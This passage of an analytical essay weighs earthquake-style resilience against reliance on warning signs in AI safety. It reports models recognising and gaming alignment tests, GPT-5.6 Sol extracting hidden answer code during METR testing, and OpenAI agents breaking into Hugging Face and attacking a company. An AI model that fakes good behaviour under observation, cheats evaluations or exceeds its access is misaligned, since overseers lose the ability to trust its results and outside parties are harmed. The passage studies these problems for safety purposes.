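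Suppose an ordinary building costs $100 million and Gold adds $5 million. Suppose also that the building has a 10% chance of a damaging earthquake in 50 years, and that the better design would save $20 million in repairs in that earthquake. The expected saving on repairs is $2 million, so to be worth its cost, the design would also have to prevent at least $30 million of losses from closure in such an earthquake. A hospital or a large employer could lose that much, but a small warehouse probably would not.

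Some of those losses would fall on tenants, customers and neighbours, so an owner may reject a design that would benefit the city as a whole. NCSEA, an American association of structural engineers, complains that nobody has the job of weighing these costs and benefits for ordinary buildings.

Cities can remove some delays without rebuilding anything. Heintz and colleagues recommend planning for enough staff, agreeing in advance how to assess damaged buildings, and setting temporary standards for living in them. For example, residents might be able to stay in a safe building without hot water if the city has already decided to allow it.

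Recovery also takes money. Insured losses from the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California were more than three times all the earthquake premiums insurers had collected in the previous 25 years. According to Heintz and colleagues, the state's earthquake insurance industry eventually collapsed.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), contrasted resilience with anticipation, which means preventing harm. He described resilience as learning from error how to bounce back in better shape. He agreed that societies should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

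Part of his argument was that many serious risks, perhaps most, are surprises, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic account from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. If a country spends money on preventing one danger and a different one arrives, that spending gives little protection, and the money is no longer available to deal with what went wrong.

Wildavsky also thought that avoiding new risks can be dangerous, because people learn to make things safer by trying them. He doubted that adding safety measures always improves safety, and devoted a chapter to this question in nuclear power plants. An extra device can fail in its own way or make a plant harder for operators to understand.

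By this reasoning, anticipation is better when people can foresee a danger and know how to prevent it, and resilience is better otherwise. Earthquakes call for some of each, and Lodge (2009) makes the same point about natural hazards in general, since governments have to decide how much to spend on defences and how to deal with the aftermath.

A building code is a form of anticipation, because its writers know that strong shaking will come and what it does to a concrete column, but they don't need to know the date. Looking for precursors is more demanding because it requires the date as well, so Wildavsky's objection to anticipation is much stronger against earthquake prediction than against building codes.

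His preference for learning from error is open to several objections. The people who suffer from an error often did not choose to take the risk. A company might save money by skipping a safety test and leave its customers to recover from the harm. Prevention can also be far cheaper than recovery, as when a builder adds a few steel hoops to strengthen a column. Finally, learning from an error is impossible if it leaves no one able to try again.

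Wildavsky's supporters also count greater wealth as part of resilience. Wealth pays for hospitals and rebuilding, but the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey showed that it is not enough unless some of it is spent on the right preparations beforehand.

### When looking for signs is worth the cost

The choice depends on the numbers. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause a $100 million loss, so the expected loss is $2 million a year.

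A programme to look for warning signs costs $0.5 million a year. When it detects the event in time, people can avoid 80% of the loss. A standing precaution costs $0.8 million a year and always avoids 60%. If *d* is the share of events that the programme detects, the net benefits in millions of dollars a year are:

- looking for signs: 2 × 0.8 × *d* − 0.5 = 1.6*d* − 0.5
- standing precaution: 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4

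At 20% detection, the programme loses $0.18 million a year, while the precaution gains $0.40 million. The programme breaks even at about 31% detection and matches the precaution's gain at about 56%.

False alarms raise these thresholds. Suppose that there are three a year and each costs $0.1 million in lost business.

| Share of events detected | Looking for signs, without false alarms ($ million a year) | Looking for signs, with false alarms ($ million a year) | Standing precaution ($ million a year) |
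|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.18 | −0.48 | 0.40 |
| 56% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The programme now has to detect 75% of events to match the precaution. Even then, it would raise about 200 false alarms for every real one, and people might stop responding before the real one came. If false alarms cost $0.7 million a year, even perfect detection would only match the precaution.

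It would also take centuries to tell whether the programme's detection rate was 20% or 56%, because the event happens about once in 50 years. But engineers can test a precaution such as a stronger wall in a laboratory, without waiting for an earthquake.

The two measures can be combined, but each reduces the value of the other. With the precaution in place, the remaining expected loss is $0.8 million a year. If detecting an event allows the programme to avoid 80% of the remaining loss, it has to detect more than 78% of events to be worth adding.

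Resilience has a further advantage when one measure helps against several dangers. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can restore them after an earthquake, a criminal attack or an AI agent's mistake. If each danger has the same probability and cost as in the example, the copies save $3.6 million a year, for a net benefit of $2.8 million. To do as well by looking for signs, the hospital would need three programmes, each with a detection rate of about 90%. The copies might also help against a danger nobody had thought to look for.

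The result reverses when no precaution can reduce the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance is 0.1% and the loss is $10 billion, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. The precaution now wastes $0.8 million. Looking for signs is worth 8*d* − 0.5 million dollars a year, so it pays for itself if it detects more than about 6% of catastrophes, or 10% with the same false-alarm costs as before. At 20% detection and without false alarms, it gains $1.1 million a year.

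This result depends heavily on the assumption that no precaution works. A precaution that avoided just 19% of the loss would match the programme with 20% detection. People could avoid 80% of the loss after seeing a sign but none of it beforehand if the protective action works but is too disruptive to keep up all the time. A city can evacuate for a few days, as Haicheng did, but it can't stay empty for fifty years. Signs are most valuable when people have a temporary action of this kind ready.

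### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide harm from AI into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Developers' safeguards mostly act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the other three "adaptation" and divide them into avoidance, defence and remedy.

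They want more adaptation because they expect control over models to become harder as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Adaptation can still work when a model has spread beyond its developer's control or someone has removed its safeguards.

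An attack on a power company could combine two of the examples. Criminals could use a model to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person) and send them to the company's staff. They could then break into its control systems and cut off the electricity.

| Type of measure | Purpose | Examples in this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Reduce the number of attempts | Make staff contact details harder to find; prosecute attackers across borders |
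| Defence | Make attempts less likely to succeed | Warn staff of suspicious emails; require a second employee to approve sensitive access |
| Remedy | Limit the damage after a successful attack | Provide backup power for hospitals; practise restarting the grid; compensate victims |

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose that without them, criminals would make 20 attempts a year, one in ten would succeed, and each success would cause $50 million of damage. The expected damage would be $100 million a year. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success would reduce it to $12.5 million, even though no single measure worked especially well.

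None of this requires a sign that a particular attack is coming. The remedies also help with causes nobody considered, since a hospital can use its generator whether criminals, a storm or an engineer's mistake cut off the power.

Planning still requires some anticipation. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a cycle in which a society identifies and forecasts risks, chooses and implements responses, and measures the results. But a society that prepared only for the risks it had identified would lack much of what Wildavsky meant by resilience.

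Adaptation can also be slow. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by a co-author of the paper, uses road safety as a precedent. Thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. This is good evidence that people can make a dangerous technology safer without giving it up. But deaths had risen for decades first, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. They also warn that some damage could become permanent if nobody stops it early.

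### How ready countries are

To decide what to improve, a government needs some idea of how well it would cope now. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for this, grouped under three headings, shown here with examples for cyberattacks.

| Heading | Meaning | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make a society easier to harm | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks |
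| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to and recovering from a shock | Incident response teams; how quickly organisations install software repairs |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the danger over years | Training of future security staff; standards for critical infrastructure |

They tried the framework on Australia using public data but did not calculate an overall score. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no agreed standard or comparable results for other countries. They found a detailed international index of preparedness for health emergencies but no equally useful one for cybersecurity.

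The trial still pointed to some improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better cybersecurity practice across government. The Medicare breach the following year fits the advice on cybersecurity, but it also shows a kind of weakness that national indicators can miss. Gandhi and colleagues suggest roughly estimating how many cybersecurity professionals a country has from the number of people there who use GitHub, a website for sharing code. A country could do well on that measure and still have an agency that checks its security inbox once a day. Sending the agency a practice warning at night would test this more directly.

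There is little direct evidence of how well resilience measures work against AI harms. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". They consider procedures for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature, but say software for detecting AI-generated content is still at an early stage.

This lack of evidence matters less for some measures than for others. Restoring a hospital's records from an offline copy is much the same job whether a criminal or an AI agent deleted them, so experience with ordinary cyberattacks is a good guide. Past experience is less useful for judging whether media-literacy lessons would protect voters from fake videos tailored to each of them.

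Testing organisations one at a time can also miss the ways they depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but Bengio and colleagues report that flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital that can work without its own AI system could still have to close if its laboratory or medicine supplier can't work without theirs.

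AI can help defenders too. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in software, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit such a flaw in 2025. But attackers can use the same kind of tool, so the overall effect depends on whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it.

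Spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience, but that figure does not show how much resilience will receive.

### Why an off switch needs a backup

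In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj (2025) argues that researchers should expect AI disasters and prepare for them. Maharaj, whose background is in ecology, wants preparations at every scale, from individuals to countries, so that one failure does not leave everyone unprotected. Her proposals include human backups for AI systems, places and online spaces kept free of AI, regular drills, and quarantine protocols that could cut a suspect system off from others until someone has checked it.

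She also argues that people will rarely use an off switch unless they have a backup. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to schedule operations, and its security staff suspect the system is altering patients' records. Leaving it on for another day has an expected cost of $1 million. Switching it off would cost $5 million a day in cancelled operations if nobody else can do the scheduling, so managers will be tempted to wait. If staff can take over with paper lists, switching it off would cost $0.5 million a day, which is less than the expected cost of leaving it on.

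The backup therefore makes it easier to act on an uncertain warning. Maharaj's list includes warning systems, and the hospital in this example needs both a warning and a backup. It also needs drills, because staff who have not scheduled operations by hand for five years may no longer be able to do it.

Maharaj prefers measures that carry little risk of their own. She points out that research on making AI more reliable can also make it more capable, and that people with bad intentions could use evaluation results to improve their systems. Teaching hospital staff to work without AI has no comparable side effect, although it takes time away from patients. She gives no evidence of how well her proposals would work, but a hospital could try most of them on a small scale.

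### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Companies and countries may neglect such preparations because they fear falling behind their rivals. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could help them get ahead. He expects "normal AI accidents", a term adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to correct mistakes.

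Jackson imagines one country developing advanced AI before another. Both gain the same yearly benefits, but the second country's losses from accidents, misuse and disruption are 5% lower. In his illustration, benefits and losses are almost equal, and the second country eventually overtakes the first.

The result depends heavily on the size of the losses. The table below gives invented figures for a runner-up that starts five years late, with yearly benefits of 100 for each country.

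| Leader's yearly losses | Leader's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Time the runner-up needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | About 2 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 100 years |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 400 years |

A 5% advantage in resilience matters a great deal only if AI causes nearly as much harm as good. Jackson says that the cost of incidents so far has been relatively modest and has mostly fallen on the people or organisations responsible, although OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company in the month his paper came out. His argument gives leaders a reason to prepare for much larger losses in the future. A simpler reason to invest in resilience now is that some measures prevent more damage than they cost.

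Several of his suggestions are cheap. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake leads to 20 unwanted deliveries instead of 20,000. Someone who lets an agent manage their money can keep some of it in an account the agent can't access. Other measures cost more. Data centre operators would need new tools to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without disconnecting everyone else, and a power company would have to maintain manual controls that it might never need.

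Jackson also describes a problem that researchers identified after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A company may decide that protecting itself is pointless if a careless supplier can still pass on the damage. This seriously hinders measures that depend on everyone taking part, but it matters less for manual controls. A power company that can run its network by hand can keep supplying electricity even if its suppliers have made no preparations.

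## Should AI safety rely less on warning signs? The argument, premise by premise

A power company that can run its network by hand does not have to foresee an AI failure in order to survive one. The earthquake record seems to support a more general argument of this kind, with five premises:

1. A long search has found no reliable precursor of individual earthquakes.
2. Warning signs of AI disasters are unreliable in the same way.
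3. Where signs are unreliable, effort does more good in detection, containment and robustness to surprise.
4. Those measures work against the AI harms that matter most.
5. Nobody can stop the hazard at its source.

The argument's conclusion is that AI safety should rely less on warning signs. The last premise is easy to leave out because it is obviously true of earthquakes.

The conclusion that AI safety should rely less on warning signs can be strong or weak. The strong version is that researchers should replace the search for signs with other work. The weak version is that they can keep searching, but nobody's safety should depend on their success. A critic could refute the strong version without refuting the weak one.

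### From earthquakes to AI

Seismologists have found no precursor reliable enough to justify an evacuation, so the premise about earthquakes is sound. But their failure is evidence about AI only if AI researchers face the same obstacles, and AI researchers can experiment on their subject in ways seismologists cannot. They can examine a model's internal workings and run the model a thousand times in an afternoon.

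Another difficulty is that an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Seismologists do not have this problem, because a fault behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching it.

### Models that recognise tests

An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it will falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish such a test from real use. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this alignment's version of the observer effect. If a model behaved well only in tests, no one could use its results to predict how it would treat customers.

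OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a stage of training when its reasoning model o3 was learning to solve hard problems but had not yet had any safety training. The share of alignment tests that o3 identified as such in its written reasoning still rose from 2% to 20.6%. Throughout, it identified no capability tests as alignment tests, so it was not simply calling everything an alignment test.

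OpenAI uses "metagaming" more broadly, for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model outside the story of the task. In one scenario, o3 had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had already submitted in private. It first reasoned that the board could not check them, then that some "hidden evaluation" might do so.

Later training made the results harder to interpret. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing its reasoning down. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to tell which.

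Other developers' models recognise tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three companies' closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

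These scores measure how well a model can recognize tests when someone asks it to look for them. A model working on a task may never check whether it is being tested, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often models check without being asked or act on the result.

If a model sometimes fails to recognise tests, testers still have some chance of seeing how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies a situation as real use. If it recognised 80% of tests and mistook 20% of real conversations for tests, it would misbehave in 20% of tests and 80% of real conversations. Testers would measure only a quarter of the true rate of misbehaviour, but they would know that something was wrong. If the model recognised 99% of tests, it would misbehave in only 1% of them, and a tester who ran 30 would have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

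Testers cannot rely on models to mention that they have recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked in six openly available models for a pattern of internal activity that separates tests from real use. They found one in all six, though it separated the two imperfectly. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* concludes that anyone who monitors only what a model writes will systematically miss awareness that the model acts on without mentioning.

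### How much difference recognition makes

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed some of the internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of which seemed to involve fake or suspicious content. With some of these features suppressed, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. One would expect this if it had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests.

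Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who looked for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. They found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

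Most models, then, probably do little to fake good behavior. But a developer needs to know about one particular model, and an average over 25 older models helps little if the new one is an exception. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator has already declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not trust the results.

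### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Capability tests can also fail because the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

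| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, on the usual method, the model looked about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

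Despite the failure of one test, METR still reached a judgement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

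METR found the open cheating reassuring in one respect, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. This is reasonable, but it means that a fall in misbehaviour could be good or bad news. To tell which, outside testers would need access to a developer's internal systems, which they seldom get before a release.

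The cheating was a kind of warning sign. About two weeks after METR's post, OpenAI agents in a separate test broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Nobody could have predicted the date or the target from METR's results, but a tendency to cheat was a good reason to isolate the next test more carefully.

### What AI researchers can do that seismologists cannot

AI researchers can use experiments to study how unreliable their warning signs are. Heidari and colleagues found their internal pattern by comparing a model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. The researchers then added the pattern to four of the models while the models were writing. This made the models mention tests more often, so the pattern has some causal effect on what they write, even though it poorly predicts any one answer.

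Heidari and colleagues had saved copies of two of the six models from several stages of training, so they could trace where the awareness came from. It was already present before the models learned to follow instructions, and it grew stronger when they did. Seismologists cannot return a fault to its condition a century ago and watch the stress build up again.

Researchers can also build a model with a known fault and see whether their methods find it. They call this a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. One team trained a model to add type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data in a program, during tests but not in real use. The hints showed when the model was acting as if in a test, so the team could check whether altering its internal activity stopped this, which it sometimes did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*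 (2026) goes further. It uses a marker to label each prompt on which the model recognises a test, while keeping the model from saying so too often. A habit that researchers have trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so a model organism is only a first test of a method.

Better tests may remove some of the problem. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models.

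The search is also new. Li and colleagues date the first systematic measurement of this ability to 2025. Defenders of earthquake prediction also asked for more time in 1997, and nearly thirty years later they still have no usable precursor. AI researchers have a stronger case for more time, because they can run in a week a test that would take seismologists decades.

On the other hand, models change while researchers are studying them. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they revealed awareness in one model could work little better than chance on another. Unlike a fault, a model may also learn to hide warning signs. OpenAI warns that training a model to stop producing a sign, such as reasoning about graders, may only make it better at avoiding detection.

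AI warning signs are therefore unreliable, but not in the same way as earthquake precursors. AI researchers have better tools for improving their warning signs than earthquake researchers do, but the model being tested may undo the improvement. This evidence concerns tests of models, so it has little bearing on signs that a criminal is about to misuse one, which come from the criminal's behaviour.

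### Whether effort does more good elsewhere

If a programme that looks for warning signs catches only one event in five, a precaution that is always in place can easily be better value. If no precaution reduces the loss, the programme is better value, so the premise holds only where precautions work.

Another problem with the argument is that some of the alternatives also rely on warning signs. A developer that monitors its models after release is still looking for signs. OpenAI points out that a model which behaved well because it expected monitoring might misbehave if it concluded that nobody was keeping records, for example in work with sensitive data. Evaluation awareness would then weaken both the test before release and the monitoring after it. Cutting a training system off from the internet does not have this weakness, because the barrier is the same whatever the model expects.

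People who worry most about unreliable tests have not proposed abandoning them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends stronger safeguards after a model's release, but also recommends that developers keep models' reasoning readable and give independent evaluators better access, both of which would improve the warning signs.

The best-known advocates of resilience also want warnings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want policymakers to make resilience their main strategy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments cannot identify AI's risks well enough in advance to rely on prevention. Yet their list of resilience measures includes early warning systems, more research on risks and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents. Capability evaluations also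 support resilience, because they help people find weak software so that it can be repaired.

### Harms that leave no second attempt

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that nobody can manage such risks by trial and error, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. Wildavsky's resilience consists largely of learning from error, so Bostrom's objection applies to its main method.

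People were able to rebuild after every disaster in the record of earthquake protection, so the record is not evidence of how well resilience would work against a disaster that made rebuilding impossible. *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, an essay by a blogger who grew up in the Bay Area, recalls that the 1906 earthquake and fire destroyed more than 28,000 buildings in San Francisco and left over half the city's population homeless. The city rebuilt, and the region rebuilt again after the 1989 earthquake. The blogger suspects that the area's technology companies have come to hold a "recovery assumption", the expectation that there will always be a next time.

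How much this matters depends on how likely such a disaster is, and estimates differ widely. The essay cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only 15% of those invited replied. In a forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%.

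Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not use such figures, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would hit.

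They also doubt that a dangerous system would stay in use for long. If a robot stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly, they argue, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before trusting it with important decisions. The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI did shut down the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, but only after its staff had let the test continue despite the June alert. The shutdown still came in time because people could repair the harm.

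Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on models behaving the same way in minor tasks as in major ones, which evaluation awareness gives reason to doubt. They accept that models can deceive testers, but regard this as an engineering problem because defenders can inspect a model's internals and add safeguards outside it. The experiments on internal patterns suggest that inspection is possible, but nobody has yet shown that it would catch deception by a model much more capable than today's.

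### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to compare defences by dividing them into three layers. A disaster kills everyone only if it gets past all three. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. This meaning of resilience is narrower than the usual one, since a hospital's backup generator would mostly count as response.

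If *c* is the chance of a catastrophe, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone, the chance of extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. Halving any one of these factors also halves *p*. Planners should therefore compare how many times a given budget could halve each factor, rather than how many percentage points it could cut.

The following figures are invented.

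| Scenario | *c* | *g* | *e* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.02% |
| AI agent that tries to kill everyone | 0.1% | 50% | 90% | 0.045% |

The AI scenario is a hundred times less likely to begin, but carries more than twice the chance of extinction because the later defences are so weak. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest they might be weak because an agent that meant to leave no survivors, unlike a virus, could anticipate people's plans, such as where they would shelter, and act against them. If its abilities had improved in one sudden step, responders would also have few opportunities to stop it.

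Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it is usually best to spend substantially on all three defences, because the cheapest improvements to each soon run out. They make an exception when a defence is almost certain to fail, because a probability of failure close to 100% is much harder to halve than a small one. For a large asteroid, they would spend on deflecting it and on securing food supplies, but nothing on response after the impact. The same reasoning favours prevention for a hostile AI agent.

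Resilience against ordinary disasters could still help indirectly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that one disaster can weaken the defences against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two aircraft collided at an airport crowded with flights diverted by a terrorist attack elsewhere. Because of the congestion, controllers could not keep taxiing aircraft off the runway. A government dealing with a failed power grid would likewise be slower to notice an AI system spreading between data centres.

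Some forms of resilience could make the worst case more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases of AI models and competition between developers, so that defenders everywhere have good tools. They concede that these policies might make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, but developers cannot take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

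*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, calls their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. Its author thinks it is especially important to keep improving defences because AI is unusual. The case for most resilience measures, such as keeping offline records in hospitals, does not depend on whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

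Detection, containment and robustness therefore work against many serious harms, including most cyberattacks and accidents. They help much less against a harm that leaves no survivors to recover, which is the most important harm to prevent on many moral views.

### Stopping the hazard at its source

People choose to build AI systems, but nobody can stop strain from building up on the Hayward Fault, which runs through the cities east of San Francisco Bay. *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley* treats this as the main difference between the two problems. It adds that studying frontier models generally makes them more capable, while studying a fault does not make it stronger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that the most effective way to prevent a risk is often to address its source.

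Developers can pause, as OpenAI did with some of its training in August 2026. But a pause delays the new models' benefits, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful rival. A long pause would need agreement among companies and probably among countries. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for international coordination in "An Alien Mind", an essay on OpenAI's alignment blog.

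Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of control at the source, specifically of nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the technical knowledge is already widespread and that the cost of training keeps falling. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they add that nuclear controls were workable only because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

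They also worry that a government trying to stop AI capabilities from spreading might have to license models and control what researchers publish. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it. It eventually lifted most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

This is a stronger argument against trying to stop models from spreading than against slowing the creation of more capable ones, because nobody can steal or copy a model that does not exist. But other developers know the same techniques, so a pause that covered only a few companies would mainly change who trained the model first.

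Even a delay of a few months could be valuable. Suppose a country's hospitals repair a tenth of their remaining software flaws each month. If restrictions delay criminals' access to a new model by six months, the hospitals can repair 47% of the flaws before the attacks begin. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they object to treating the delay as a substitute for the repairs.

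The ability to pause also makes warning signs much more valuable, because a pause is a temporary action that people can take in response to them, like the evacuation at Haicheng. Developers need some evidence to decide when to start a pause and when it is safe to end it.

Some actors have more power than others to stop the hazard. A hospital manager has no more control over the next frontier model than over the nearest fault, and a small country with no AI developers of its own has little more. The earthquake comparison fits them closely, and they have good reason to spend on backups and drills before trying to foresee which model will fail. The comparison is weaker for a large developer, or a government with authority over one, because they have some control over the hazard itself.

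### What each conclusion needs

| Premise | Strong conclusion: replace the search for signs | Weak conclusion: stop depending on it |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes have no reliable precursor | Useful as an analogy | Not needed |
| AI warning signs are unreliable | They must be so poor that improving them is not worth the cost | They must sometimes fail |
| Effort does more good in other measures | This must hold even after the cheapest of those measures are in place | The other measures must be worth their cost |
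| Those measures work against the worst harms | Needed | They must work against some serious harms |
| Nobody can stop the hazard at its source | Needed, because a pause gives signs a use | Not needed |

The strong conclusion fails for developers and the governments that regulate them, because they can act at the source, the worst harms may leave no chance to recover, and research on warning signs is making progress. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' point about diminishing returns also counts against the conclusion, since even if the first million dollars does more good in incident response than in evaluations, the hundredth million may not.

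The weak conclusion holds despite all these objections. METR's three estimates show that an important test can fail, and the alert that OpenAI's staff discounted in June shows that people can misjudge even a good warning sign. The AI evidence supports this conclusion on its own, without Parkfield or any other evidence from earthquakes.

Relying less on warning signs would mean never removing a safeguard solely because a test result was reassuring. If a sign is missed, containment and recovery can protect against harms that people can repair. Protection against irreparable harms has to come earlier, for instance from requiring a safety case before a training run continues, which limits the hazard at its source without waiting for a sign.

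### Whether preparedness encourages risk-taking

A developer that knows hospitals have backups might release a model sooner, just as a driver with a seat belt might drive faster. If so, some of the benefit of preparedness would disappear.

If preparedness reduced the damage from each AI incident by 40%, developers would have to cause 67% more incidents to cancel the benefit. If they caused 25% more, total damage would still be 25% lower than before. Road deaths fell after seat belts and other safety measures spread, which suggests that the net effect can be good.

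The calculation is much worse for harms that preparedness does not reduce. If the same developers also took 25% more chances with a catastrophe that nobody could survive, its probability would rise by a quarter. A country's annual losses from AI could then fall, which would look like success, while its chance of an irrecoverable disaster rose.

There is little direct evidence on how AI developers respond to other people's precautions. The blogger suggests that living with earthquakes taught Silicon Valley to tolerate danger, but acknowledges that this is a hypothesis about culture with no proof of cause. In a 2018 experiment the essay also describes, Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu gave 750 Bay Area residents different probabilities of a major earthquake and found that the probability made no difference to how much the residents intended to prepare. People who react so little to a change in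 danger might also react little to a change in protection, but a household deciding whether to store water is a poor model of a company racing its competitors.

Relying on warning signs can also encourage risk-taking. A developer that trusts its evaluations may treat a good result as permission to go ahead, and the public may relax if it expects a warning, as some people in Japan may have done about the predicted Tokai earthquake. So the objection that preparedness encourages risk-taking is no reason to prefer warning signs.

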